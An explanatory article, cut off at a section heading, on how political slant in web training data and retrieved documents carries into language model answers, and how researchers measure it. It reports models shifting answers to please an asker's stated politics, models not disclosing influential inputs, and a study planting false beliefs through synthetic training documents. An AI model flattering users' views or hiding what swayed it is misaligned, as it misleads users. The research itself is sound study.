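# How ideological and rhetorical slant in training or retrieved text carries over into language model answers

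## What slant is and how text reaches a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, most of it from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Much of that writing is slanted. Newspapers lean left or right, ministries defend their policies, drug companies promote their products, and campaign groups argue for their causes. Researchers study whether these leanings carry over into the models' answers, by what route, and how strongly.

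A text has slant when it systematically favours one side through the claims it makes, the facts it selects or the wording it uses. Slant differs from error. A health ministry's vaccination leaflet and a pamphlet against vaccination are both slanted, though one may be far more accurate.

### Three layers of slant

The easiest layer of slant to spot is stance, which is a text's support for or opposition to a given policy, person or claim. For example, Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing stances on Crimea, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a large collection of government-controlled news.

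The choice of facts can also slant a text. Fan, White and colleagues (2019) call this informational bias in *In Plain Sight*, which compares how Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post covered the same 100 events. In one of these events, Democratic presidential candidates demanded to see the full Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox News added that several candidates were using petitions on the subject to collect supporters' email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but here it makes the demand look opportunistic. The Huffington Post leaned the other way, presenting future interference by President Trump as a fact when it was a guess.

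The remaining layer is register, the tone and style of a text. A press release and a journal abstract can describe the same drug and leave quite different impressions. Register also includes loaded wording, which Fan and colleagues call lexical bias. Their example is a Fox News sentence in which Paul Ryan withstands "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions".

An editor can take out the guffaws and keep the meaning of the sentence. Slanted selection is harder to fix because the slant lies in what the article includes, and a reader may notice it only by comparing other accounts of the same event. It is also common. Annotators marked 1,727 slanted passages in the 300 articles and classed 72% of them as informational. Nearly half of those were in quotations rather than the journalist's own words. The articles were American political news, so the proportion may not hold for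 advertising or medical writing. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) points out that informational bias can take a completely factual and neutral form, and this applies to other kinds of writing too. A chatbot that restates a partisan article in calm prose may therefore remove the loaded words but keep the same selection of facts.

### Two accurate answers to one question

In an imaginary country, workers in group A earn 15% more on average than workers in group B. Statisticians have established four facts that may help explain the gap. Members of B work fewer paid hours, and more of them work in low-paying trades. Employers invite B applicants to interview less often than A applicants with identical CVs, and they promote B employees less often than A employees with the same performance rating.

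Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, judgements or remedies stand out more than others. For example, one answer might explain a pay gap by workers' hours and occupations, and another by interviews and promotions. The first makes workers' choices look like the cause and career advice the obvious remedy, while the second points to employers and discrimination law. Every sentence in both answers can be true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in either.

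Giving all four facts equal space could also mislead. If hours alone accounted for 12 of the 15 percentage points, for example, an answer that led with hours would be proportionate. Calling an answer slanted therefore requires a view of what a fair selection would contain, and people can disagree about that.

In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked a model how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump had influenced his victory in a special congressional election in North Carolina, given earlier controversies in the district. They supplied three articles, from outlets rated left, right and centre. The left-leaning article focused on the scandal surrounding the race and on a candidate who had been running for more than two years. The right-leaning one described Trump's election-eve rally and his attacks on the Democratic candidate. The centre article reported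 that allegations of illegal ballot harvesting had voided the previous result. The model's answer credited the rally with energising Republican voters and mentioned the fraud controversy only near the end, as a reason for Republicans to consolidate their base. Some emphasis on the rally is expected because the question was about Trump, but the treatment of the fraud controversy is harder to explain that way.

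### How training and retrieval work

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of them. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The training program then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. Formally, it reduces the sum, over all tokens in the collection, of

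−log *p*(next token | preceding tokens).

This quantity does not depend on whether a passage is true or fair, or on who paid for it. If most documents that mention a certain tax call it a burden, "burden" becomes a more likely continuation in text about that tax.

Most companies keep their training data secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Post-training turned each base model, which predicts text, into an assistant. The model learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally to earn rewards through reinforcement learning. The stages before post-training took about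 47 days for the larger model, and post-training took about nine. Slant can enter through the web pages used in pretraining, the example answers, or the choice of which answer counts as better.

Fine-tuning is additional training on a chosen dataset, usually much smaller and less varied than the pretraining data. It changes the model's weights, just as pretraining does. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own reports, or a researcher might use a few thousand political essays.

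Retrieval works differently. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and places them in the model's input along with the question. *RA-DIT* (2023) describes a common design. The system cuts its documents into chunks, and an embedder, a model that converts text into lists of numbers called vectors, produces one vector for the query *q* and one for each chunk *c*. The match between them is the product of the two vectors:

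*s*(*q*, *c*) = **E**_q(*q*) · **E**_d(*c*).

The system places the highest-scoring chunks before the user's question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, showed that this improves a model's predictions without further training or changes to its weights.

Pretraining and fine-tuning change the model itself, so they affect every later conversation, whereas a retrieved document affects only the answers for which it is in the input. Retrieval also keeps the document's name and web address, so the system can cite it. Standard pretraining does not equip a model to cite its sources, as *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) notes. A single article may well reach a model both ways, since developers train on the open web and chatbots search it.

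### Transfer as a difference

Suppose a chatbot speaks favourably of a policy after reading favourable articles about it. It might have done so anyway. Transfer is the part of the answer that the slant accounts for, and its definition is a comparison between two versions of the same process:

transfer = slant of answers after slanted text − slant of answers after comparable unslanted text.

The best comparison text is a same-topic neutral control, which covers the same subject at the same length without the slant under test. Suppose a model favours a policy in 50% of its answers before additional training, in 70% after training on partisan articles, and in 62% after training on neutral articles about the same policy. Of the 20-point rise after partisan training, 12 points come from training on the topic and 8 from transfer of the slant. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a single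 pair of answers shows very little.

As Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *State media control influences large language models*, the ideal version of this comparison for pretraining would be to alter the training data of a large commercial model and measure how its responses change. Nobody can do this, because companies do not disclose how they train their models, and building many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text costs too much. Researchers instead approximate it by giving smaller open models extra training.

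The comparison is easy to make with retrieved text, because a researcher can change the input and ask again. If part of the input led to a statement, removing that part should change the response. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this principle to trace statements back to passages, and *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a scoring rule. The researchers supply a piece of text that points to a particular answer, record whether the model gives that answer, then withhold the text and ask four more times. When the model gives the suggested answer with the text present, the text counts as influential if that answer appears at most once in the four tries without it. If the answer appears three or four times, the text merely matched what the model tends to answer anyway. If it appears twice, the case is not scored.

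This rule distinguishes answers that depend on a text from answers that only agree with it, which counting matching answers cannot do. However, it does not isolate slant, because withholding an article removes its information as well as its leaning. A large change may show only that the answer depended on the article's facts. Replacing the article with a neutral one on the same subject comes closer to the definition above. The rule also counts only changed answers, so it would miss a text that made an existing opinion more one-sided.

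### Repeating, reporting and adopting

Suppose an association of sugar producers publishes a page arguing that lack of exercise, more than sugar, drives obesity. A chatbot could repeat the claim, stating in its own voice that lack of exercise is the main cause. It could report the claim by attributing it to the association, perhaps adding what other researchers have found. Or it could adopt the view. If asked about a tax on soft drinks, which the page never mentions, it would then argue against the tax on the producers' grounds.

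Critics and defenders of chatbots often disagree because they count different things. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), an audit of Russian propaganda, separately counted answers that repeated a Kremlin narrative, answers that presented a Kremlin perspective without correction, and answers that cited a Kremlin-linked site. The best model differed by count. Google's Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and OpenAI's ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. A citation alone is weak evidence of harm. Even the Global Disinformation Index, which campaigns against disinformation, accepts in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that quoting a hostile state's site need not be a problem if the answer clearly names the source and puts its claims in context.

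A model can repeat a claim without using it anywhere else, so adoption requires a different test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a model, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They either put the claim in the prompt or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with it, mixed with ordinary web pages. With both methods, the model used the false temperature in tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When a second model argued against the false claims over four turns, the prompted model often gave them up, while the trained model usually defended them unless they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

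How text reaches a model also seems to affect whether its answers attribute the information to a source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a labelled part of a small model's prompt. When the ordinary model's answer agreed with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. Answers from models trained on documents asserting the fact usually presented it as the model's own knowledge.

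Models may not generally disclose what they take from their input. Zhou and colleagues had users suggest answers to quiz questions and told the models to name any information they had relied on. Nine of eleven frontier models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. A difference in measurement may explain much of the gap between this result and Sutradhar and Roger's. Sutradhar and Roger counted mentions in the model's reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues looked at the final answer, which is the part a user reads.

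All three experiments concern discrete claims or answers, most of them checkable. Slant often consists of true statements, so a model has no falsehood to detect. A model's resistance to a wrong baking temperature is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a one-sided selection of facts. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) provides more direct evidence that political leanings can spread to new questions. It found that fine-tuning on professional material about investment, revenue forecasts and pricing shifted models' political answers outside economics.

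### Interests out of sight

A chatbot's answer gives readers fewer cues to possible slant than a newspaper whose owner's politics they know or a brochure that carries a drug company's logo. Waight and colleagues write that training "severs information and opinion from their source", and a ministry's wording can then reach the reader as neutral explanation. They make the argument about governments but extend it to companies, interest groups and religious denominations. An organisation that publishes a great deal of free, consistently worded text gains weight in the training data whether or not it meant to influence language models.

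Retrieval can restore some of the missing cues through links and citations. But Lai and colleagues observe that the reader of a RAG answer typically sees the finished text, not the competing accounts behind it. A list of links also does not show which facts the model left out.

Scale makes slant a concern for society. A partisan newspaper mostly reaches people who chose it, while a popular chatbot can spread the same slant to millions who would never have opened that newspaper. A chatbot could also reduce slant, since an answer drawn from several outlets may be more balanced than any one of them. Speakers of languages with little text online benefit less from this balancing. In Uyghur, for example, state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*.

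## How slant is measured in documents and in answers

To measure transfer, researchers need to quantify the slant of a model's answers, and they may also want to quantify the slant of the original text. They can do this in several ways, and the same chatbot can look strongly left-wing on one test and fairly balanced on another.

### Classifying documents

A document classifier assigns a text a label, such as left, right or neutral, or a position on a scale. Researchers can train a classifier on labelled examples, or describe the scale to a large language model and ask it for a score. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) took the second approach, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate segments of American television news on a scale with 50 as the neutral midpoint. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.92, out of a maximum of 1, with the average scores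 of three trained research assistants.

Precision and recall describe a classifier's errors. For the label "right-leaning", they are:

precision = articles correctly labelled right-leaning / all articles labelled right-leaning

recall = articles correctly labelled right-leaning / all articles that really are right-leaning

Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles lean right. A classifier labels 80 articles right-leaning, and 60 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). A classifier can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had language models detect hate speech, a similar labelling task. On texts about Asian people, two of the models had the same precision, 63%, but one found 73% of the hateful texts and the other only 29%.

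Unequal recall is a particular problem when measuring slant. If a classifier finds 80% of left-leaning articles but only 50% of right-leaning ones, and calls the rest neutral, an evenly split collection will appear to lean left. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), language models classifying news correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. These results are compatible with the high correlation for television news, because a model can rank texts correctly and still rarely use the extreme labels.

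A classifier may also learn something other than slant, such as the house style of a newspaper. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) therefore compared its trained classifier with human coders who had not seen the outlet's name. The classifier correctly categorised over 70% of the articles that these coders considered clearly partisan. Classifiers can also perform worse on a new kind of text. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies* found that models trained on congressional speeches did poorly on television news. These weaknesses matter most when researchers classify millions of training documents and can read only a small sample themselves.

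### Questionnaires

Researchers often measure a model's own leaning by giving it a political questionnaire. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

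Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, provided the first strong evidence that a model's score depends on how researchers ask. They gave ten models the four options without requiring them to choose one. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Of 100 invalid responses the researchers read, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Yet ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to pick an option, which rules out the balanced answer a user might have received.

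Small changes in the wording of the prompt also shifted the scores. When the researchers asked a Mistral model how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. Across ten such rewordings, the model's scores varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, though they always stayed left-wing and libertarian. On 23 of the 62 propositions, the model usually agreed when choosing an option but usually disagreed when writing freely, in something like a blog post.

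These were models from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models under 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Changing the language often shifted scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The larger models still scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, so averaging over many combinations can reveal a general direction that a single run cannot establish.

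The order of the options also causes errors. *QSTN* (2025) reports that nine models all favoured an option more when it came last. One small Llama model chose the same answer over 20 times more often when it came last than when it came first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *GYROval* (2026) reports that telling a model the order is random does not solve this. Researchers have to ask in several orders and average the results.

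When Political Compass scores are averaged over reversed option orders, a score near the centre may not reflect any political position. Debevc and colleagues worked out the test's scoring formula by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website. They found that a model that always picks the first option scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. After averaging over reversed orders, the same model scores zero on both axes and looks like a perfect centrist. The smallest model they tested did score near zero, and its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance.

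Models also adjust their answers to the person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six frontier models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked to guess which answer an asker who gave no identity wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The left lean without an introduction may therefore be partly sycophancy, but users who do not mention their politics may well still encounter it.

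Even a stable questionnaire score may not predict how a model handles a concrete decision. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that 66 models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss election questionnaire. But when eight leading models read official summaries of 48 real referendums and voted yes or no, most sided with centre and centre-right parties. Two models voted no on at least 83% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Part of the difference may come from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote, and eight models is a small sample.

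Researchers disagree about how much the wording of a prompt matters compared with the choice of model. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained under 2%. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. However, share-of-variation figures always depend on what the researchers chose to vary, and that study added ideological framings to the prompt, a much bigger change than rephrasing a question.

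In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on political and neutral datasets, across four kinds of task. The political and neutral datasets each significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16 cases. The neutral datasets significantly changed the social score in 15 cases, and the political ones did so in 13. A change in score after fine-tuning on partisan text is therefore not enough to show that the text's slant carried over to the model. But these counts don't include the direction or size of the changes, so the political text may still have had an effect of its own.

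Questionnaires remain popular because they are easy to run at scale. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million responses to the Political Compass. They note that collecting free-text answers on that scale would have been impractical.

### Counting the arguments in an answer

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in a questionnaire. A more realistic test is to ask open questions and record the percentage of answers that contain arguments from only the left, only the right, or both.

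In June 2026, the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) measured slant in six models' answers to more than two dozen political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. Each answer could be at most 30 words long, and Schaul labelled the answers by hand. To check for consistency, the Post asked each question five times and had another language model label those answers. Its labels agreed with Schaul's in 98% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

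*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reran the test on two of the models and removed the constraints step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments. The first row has the Post's own figures, and the other rows come from the rerun.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80.0% | 43.3% |
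| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions on length or style | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit is a serious flaw, since a balanced answer needs room for two positions. Removing fringe questions is more a matter of judgement. The rerun kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Few people in either party would call a chatbot biased for opposing such conquest, but every rule of this kind also changes what the test measures.

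A more basic problem with counting arguments is that an answer can include both sides and still favour one. When the rerun scored the answers in the last row more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. The answer about Dan Bishop's election victory would also pass a simple count, because it mentioned the fraud controversy, though only near the end. Scoring an answer fact by fact can detect some of the slant that counting sides misses.

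### Comparing answers in pairs

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to place one on a scale. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and decides which leans further in a given direction. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) identifies the number of comparisons as a drawback. With 24 models, there are 276 possible pairs for every question.

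Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who wrote the questions that the Post later used, ran the largest study of this kind. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* collected 180,126 judgements of 24 models from 10,007 Americans. The raters did not know which model had written which answer, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Raters, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem more balanced.

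This method measures the slant that readers notice, which is useful to a company worried about its reputation. It is less suited to measuring informational bias, which readers easily miss. The raters were also all American, so their ratings may not apply in a country like Norway, where an answer that seems left-wing to Americans may seem ordinary.

Pairwise results can differ from average scores. Suppose, for example, that a researcher trains one copy of a model on articles in favour of rent control and another on neutral articles about it. Both copies answer five questions, and a rater scores each answer from −2 (strongly against rent control) to +2 (strongly in favour).

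| Training text | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable articles | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Neutral articles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +0.4 |

The mean lean scores differ by only 0.2. In a pairwise comparison, however, the copy trained on favourable articles gives the more favourable answer to four of the five questions. The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

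win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons = 4/5 = 80%.

The win rate ignores how large each difference is, while one unusual answer can distort the mean enough to hide a consistent shift. Five questions are also far too few, because if the two copies were equally likely to win each comparison, this one would still win at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

### Similarity to a reference text

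Another approach compares an answer with a reference text, such as a party manifesto or a press release. A program turns each text into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity of the two:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Cosine similarity is the dot product that a retriever uses to match documents to a query, divided by the lengths of the two vectors so that longer texts do not score higher just for being long. For vectors of word counts, it ranges from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

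Plain word counts give too much weight to words such as "the". TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying the number of times a word occurs in a text by

log(number of texts in the collection / number of texts containing the word).

TF-IDF gives a weight of zero to a word that appears in every text and a high weight to a rare phrase from a press release. This makes it good at detecting borrowed wording, but it does not distinguish agreement from disagreement. "The tax will destroy jobs" and "The tax will not destroy jobs" have a cosine similarity of 0.91 on plain word counts, and removing common words such as "not" would make them identical. "The levy will wipe out employment" means almost the same as the first sentence, but the similarity between the two is only 0.37.

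An embedding model handles paraphrases better because it gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. But two opposing articles about the same tax also share much of their meaning, so their vectors may be similar too. An answer's similarity to a slanted text is therefore informative only when compared with its similarity to a neutral or opposing text on the same topic.

Economists have long used word choice to place texts between two political camps. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using word and phrase weights based on speeches in Congress. The scores had modest positive correlations with those of seven other slant classifiers. Lexical multidimensional analysis instead finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without naming the camps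 beforehand.

### When the judge is slanted

Because people take a long time to read thousands of answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares them. A judge with its own slant can still give the correct difference between two means. If it scored every answer in the rent-control example 0.3 points too low, the means would become 0.3 and 0.1, and the difference would still be 0.2. But if it treated mild support for rent control as neutral and scored every +1 as 0, the means would become −0.2 and +0.4, and training on favourable articles would seem to have turned the model against rent control.

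The order of the answers can also sway judges. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which developers use to score answers in post-training, and found this bias in all of them. Most preferred the first option to the last. Researchers can show each pair in both orders, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did even with human raters. A judge that always picks the first answer will then produce a win rate of exactly 50%, so it helps to check how often its verdict changes with the order.

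LLM judges are most reliable on simple questions. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether an answer agreed with a proposition, disagreed or did neither, and it matched human labels in at least 99% of cases. Debevc and colleagues found that automated judges agreed about an answer's broad stance but not about subtler qualities, such as how direct it was. Judging whether an answer has selected its facts fairly is probably closer to judging these subtler qualities.

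One remedy is to use judges from several companies. The LessWrong rerun used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each agreed with most of the other's labels (94% in one direction and 85% in the other). A Google model reviewed the cases where the Anthropic judge disagreed with the OpenAI judge. The post's author then labelled 30 answers without seeing the OpenAI judge's labels, and all 30 matched. However, judges from different companies may share the same slant. Barmettler found that leading models from 19 families answered the Swiss questionnaire more similarly to one another than politicians within a single party did.

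Human raters are a more independent check if they don't know which model or training text produced an answer. They have political views too, so it helps to recruit them from different sides and report each side's ratings separately. How much they disagree also shows how much agreement a researcher can reasonably expect from an LLM judge.

Some tests need no judge. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used questionnaires written by people and measured the probability the model gave each answer, averaged over two answer orders. One was a German questionnaire that awards two points when the model and a party take the same position and one point when exactly one of them is neutral. This method avoids bias from a judge but still has the weaknesses of questionnaires, so the two methods are most useful together. If judged answers and questionnaire scores both shift towards the slant of the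 training text, and neither does after neutral training, a biased judge is unlikely to explain the shift.

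## The political content of training corpora and how well it predicts model opinions

If slant in training text carries over into answers, a model's opinions should resemble those in the text it learned from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) checks this in three families of models with public training data. In the latest version of the study, these are OLMo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI). The researchers chose families with separate training data so that any similarity between the models would not simply come from shared documents.

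### What the corpora contain

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples, including 200,000 documents each from Falcon's and Pythia's corpora. Samples of this size seem large enough, because in an earlier version of the study, doubling a sample from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the share of left-leaning text only from 4.1% to 4.3%.

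Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. The neutral group included sports reports and arithmetic problems as well as balanced political articles.

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora leaned left or right. For scale, 5% of OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 300 billion tokens. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In the post-training data, only 2.46% of documents leaned either way, but the imbalance was greater, at about 4.5 to 1 in the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used to train OLMo 3 and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers it was trained to reproduce. Common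 words in these political documents include "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful", so part of the imbalance may come from answers that decline to insult a group of people.

Left-leaning and right-leaning text also came from different sources. In the earlier version of the study, which used the data behind OLMo 2, the largest sources of left-leaning documents included the Guardian and HuffPost. Right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and from online communities such as FreeRepublic. The two groups also framed the same subjects differently, a kind of slant that a count of documents on each side does not capture. On climate change, for example, right-leaning documents stressed economic stability and national sovereignty, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority.

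The classifiers probably understate the imbalance. The researchers tested them on American news articles that people had labelled. Qwen correctly identified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma had a similar gap (68% and 50%). The test set had 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but Qwen's precision and recall imply a ratio of only 1.2 to 1 in its labels. If the classifiers make the same errors on web pages, the true left-to-right ratios in the corpora are higher than the reported ones.

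Neutral documents wrongly labelled as political could have the opposite effect. Nearly 95% of the documents are neutral, so if the classifiers mislabelled just 1% of them, these errors would make up about a sixth of all documents labelled political. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, language models often mistook neutral articles for left-leaning ones, and the same error here would exaggerate the imbalance.

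Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without a classifier, by counting documents from 94 popular American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of these documents, but this is weaker support than it seems because 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning. The count also leaves out blogs, where much of the right-leaning text appears.

### From 239 statements to a correlation

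The researchers then compared the positions of the corpora and the models on eight policy issues. They used a language model to identify whether documents in the corpora supported or opposed each policy. The table shows percentages for RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's training corpus, calculated from the study's counts and excluding documents that took no position.

| Policy | Usual side | Documents in support |
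|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 79% |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | Left | 76% |
| Expanded welfare state | Left | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 61% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 46% |
| Law and order | Right | 43% |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | Right | 29% |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | Right | 26% |

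The researchers measured the models' positions with 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires, which help voters find a party that matches their views. Agreeing with a call for stricter asylum rules, for example, would count as support for restrictive migration policy. Because questionnaire scores depend on wording, each model responded to every statement 30 times in each of 72 wordings, for a total of more than 500,000 responses. The researchers combined the responses on each issue into one score.

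Each model and corpus then had eight pairs of numbers. If *x* is the corpus's support for a policy and *y* is the model's, the Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the eight policies. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

| Model | Training data | *r* | 95% interval |
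|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Later pretraining corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | Pairs of answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, finished assistant | Pairs of answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
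| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The seven correlations average 0.88. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. Invalid and inconsistent answers add noise, so they probably make the link look weaker than it is.

### What the correlation can show

Much of the correlation arises because the corpora and the models all lean left. In RefinedWeb, every left-wing policy has majority support and every right-wing policy has minority support. A model that supported all four left-wing policies equally and opposed all four right-wing policies equally would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb figures, slightly higher than Falcon 2's, although its scores would contain no information about which left-wing policies the corpus favours most. The result is therefore good evidence that models lean the same way as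 their training data, but much weaker evidence that a corpus predicts a model's opinion on a particular issue. Law and order shows some sign of a closer match, as it had the weakest stance in most corpora and in most models.

The study also cannot show that a model resembles its own corpus more than another model's. The positions of RefinedWeb and the Pile are correlated at 0.997, so a model that matches one will match the other almost equally well. A stricter test would need corpora whose positions differ more.

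Having only eight issues makes the estimates imprecise but doesn't push them in a particular direction. Falcon 2's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The average also depends heavily on the OLMo 3 family, which is involved in five of the seven comparisons.

Using language models as classifiers could make the measured correlation between corpus and model opinions too low or too high. Random errors lower it by adding noise to the estimates of the corpus's positions. In a test of this task, Qwen 3.6 had an average precision of 77% and a recall of 88%, so some of its errors could be random. The correlation would be too high if the classifier's errors leaned the same way as the opinions of the model being studied. For example, if language models tend to read ambiguous articles about policing as critical of the police, and also tend to criticise the police in their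 own answers, the corpus and the model will seem to agree more than they do.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that partisan documents caused the models' opinions. A model might pick up a political lean from scientific papers and encyclopaedias that the classifiers labelled neutral, or from choices its developers made later. Treating the correlation as a measure of cause would probably exaggerate the influence of partisan text. The correlation of 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model is more informative than those for the finished assistant, because later choices cannot explain a base model's opinions.

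*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, found a similar link on more questions. It compared eight models with five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, the researchers searched the corpora for keywords such as "lethal injection" and used a Llama model to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The models' answers closely followed the corpora but not the opinions of surveyed Americans. However, only the two OLMo models had been trained on one of the corpora, so for most of the others the researchers substituted a similar public collection. Party politics may also have inflated the correlation between models and corpora, since many of the rulings divide Republicans and Democrats.

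### Developers' choices after pretraining

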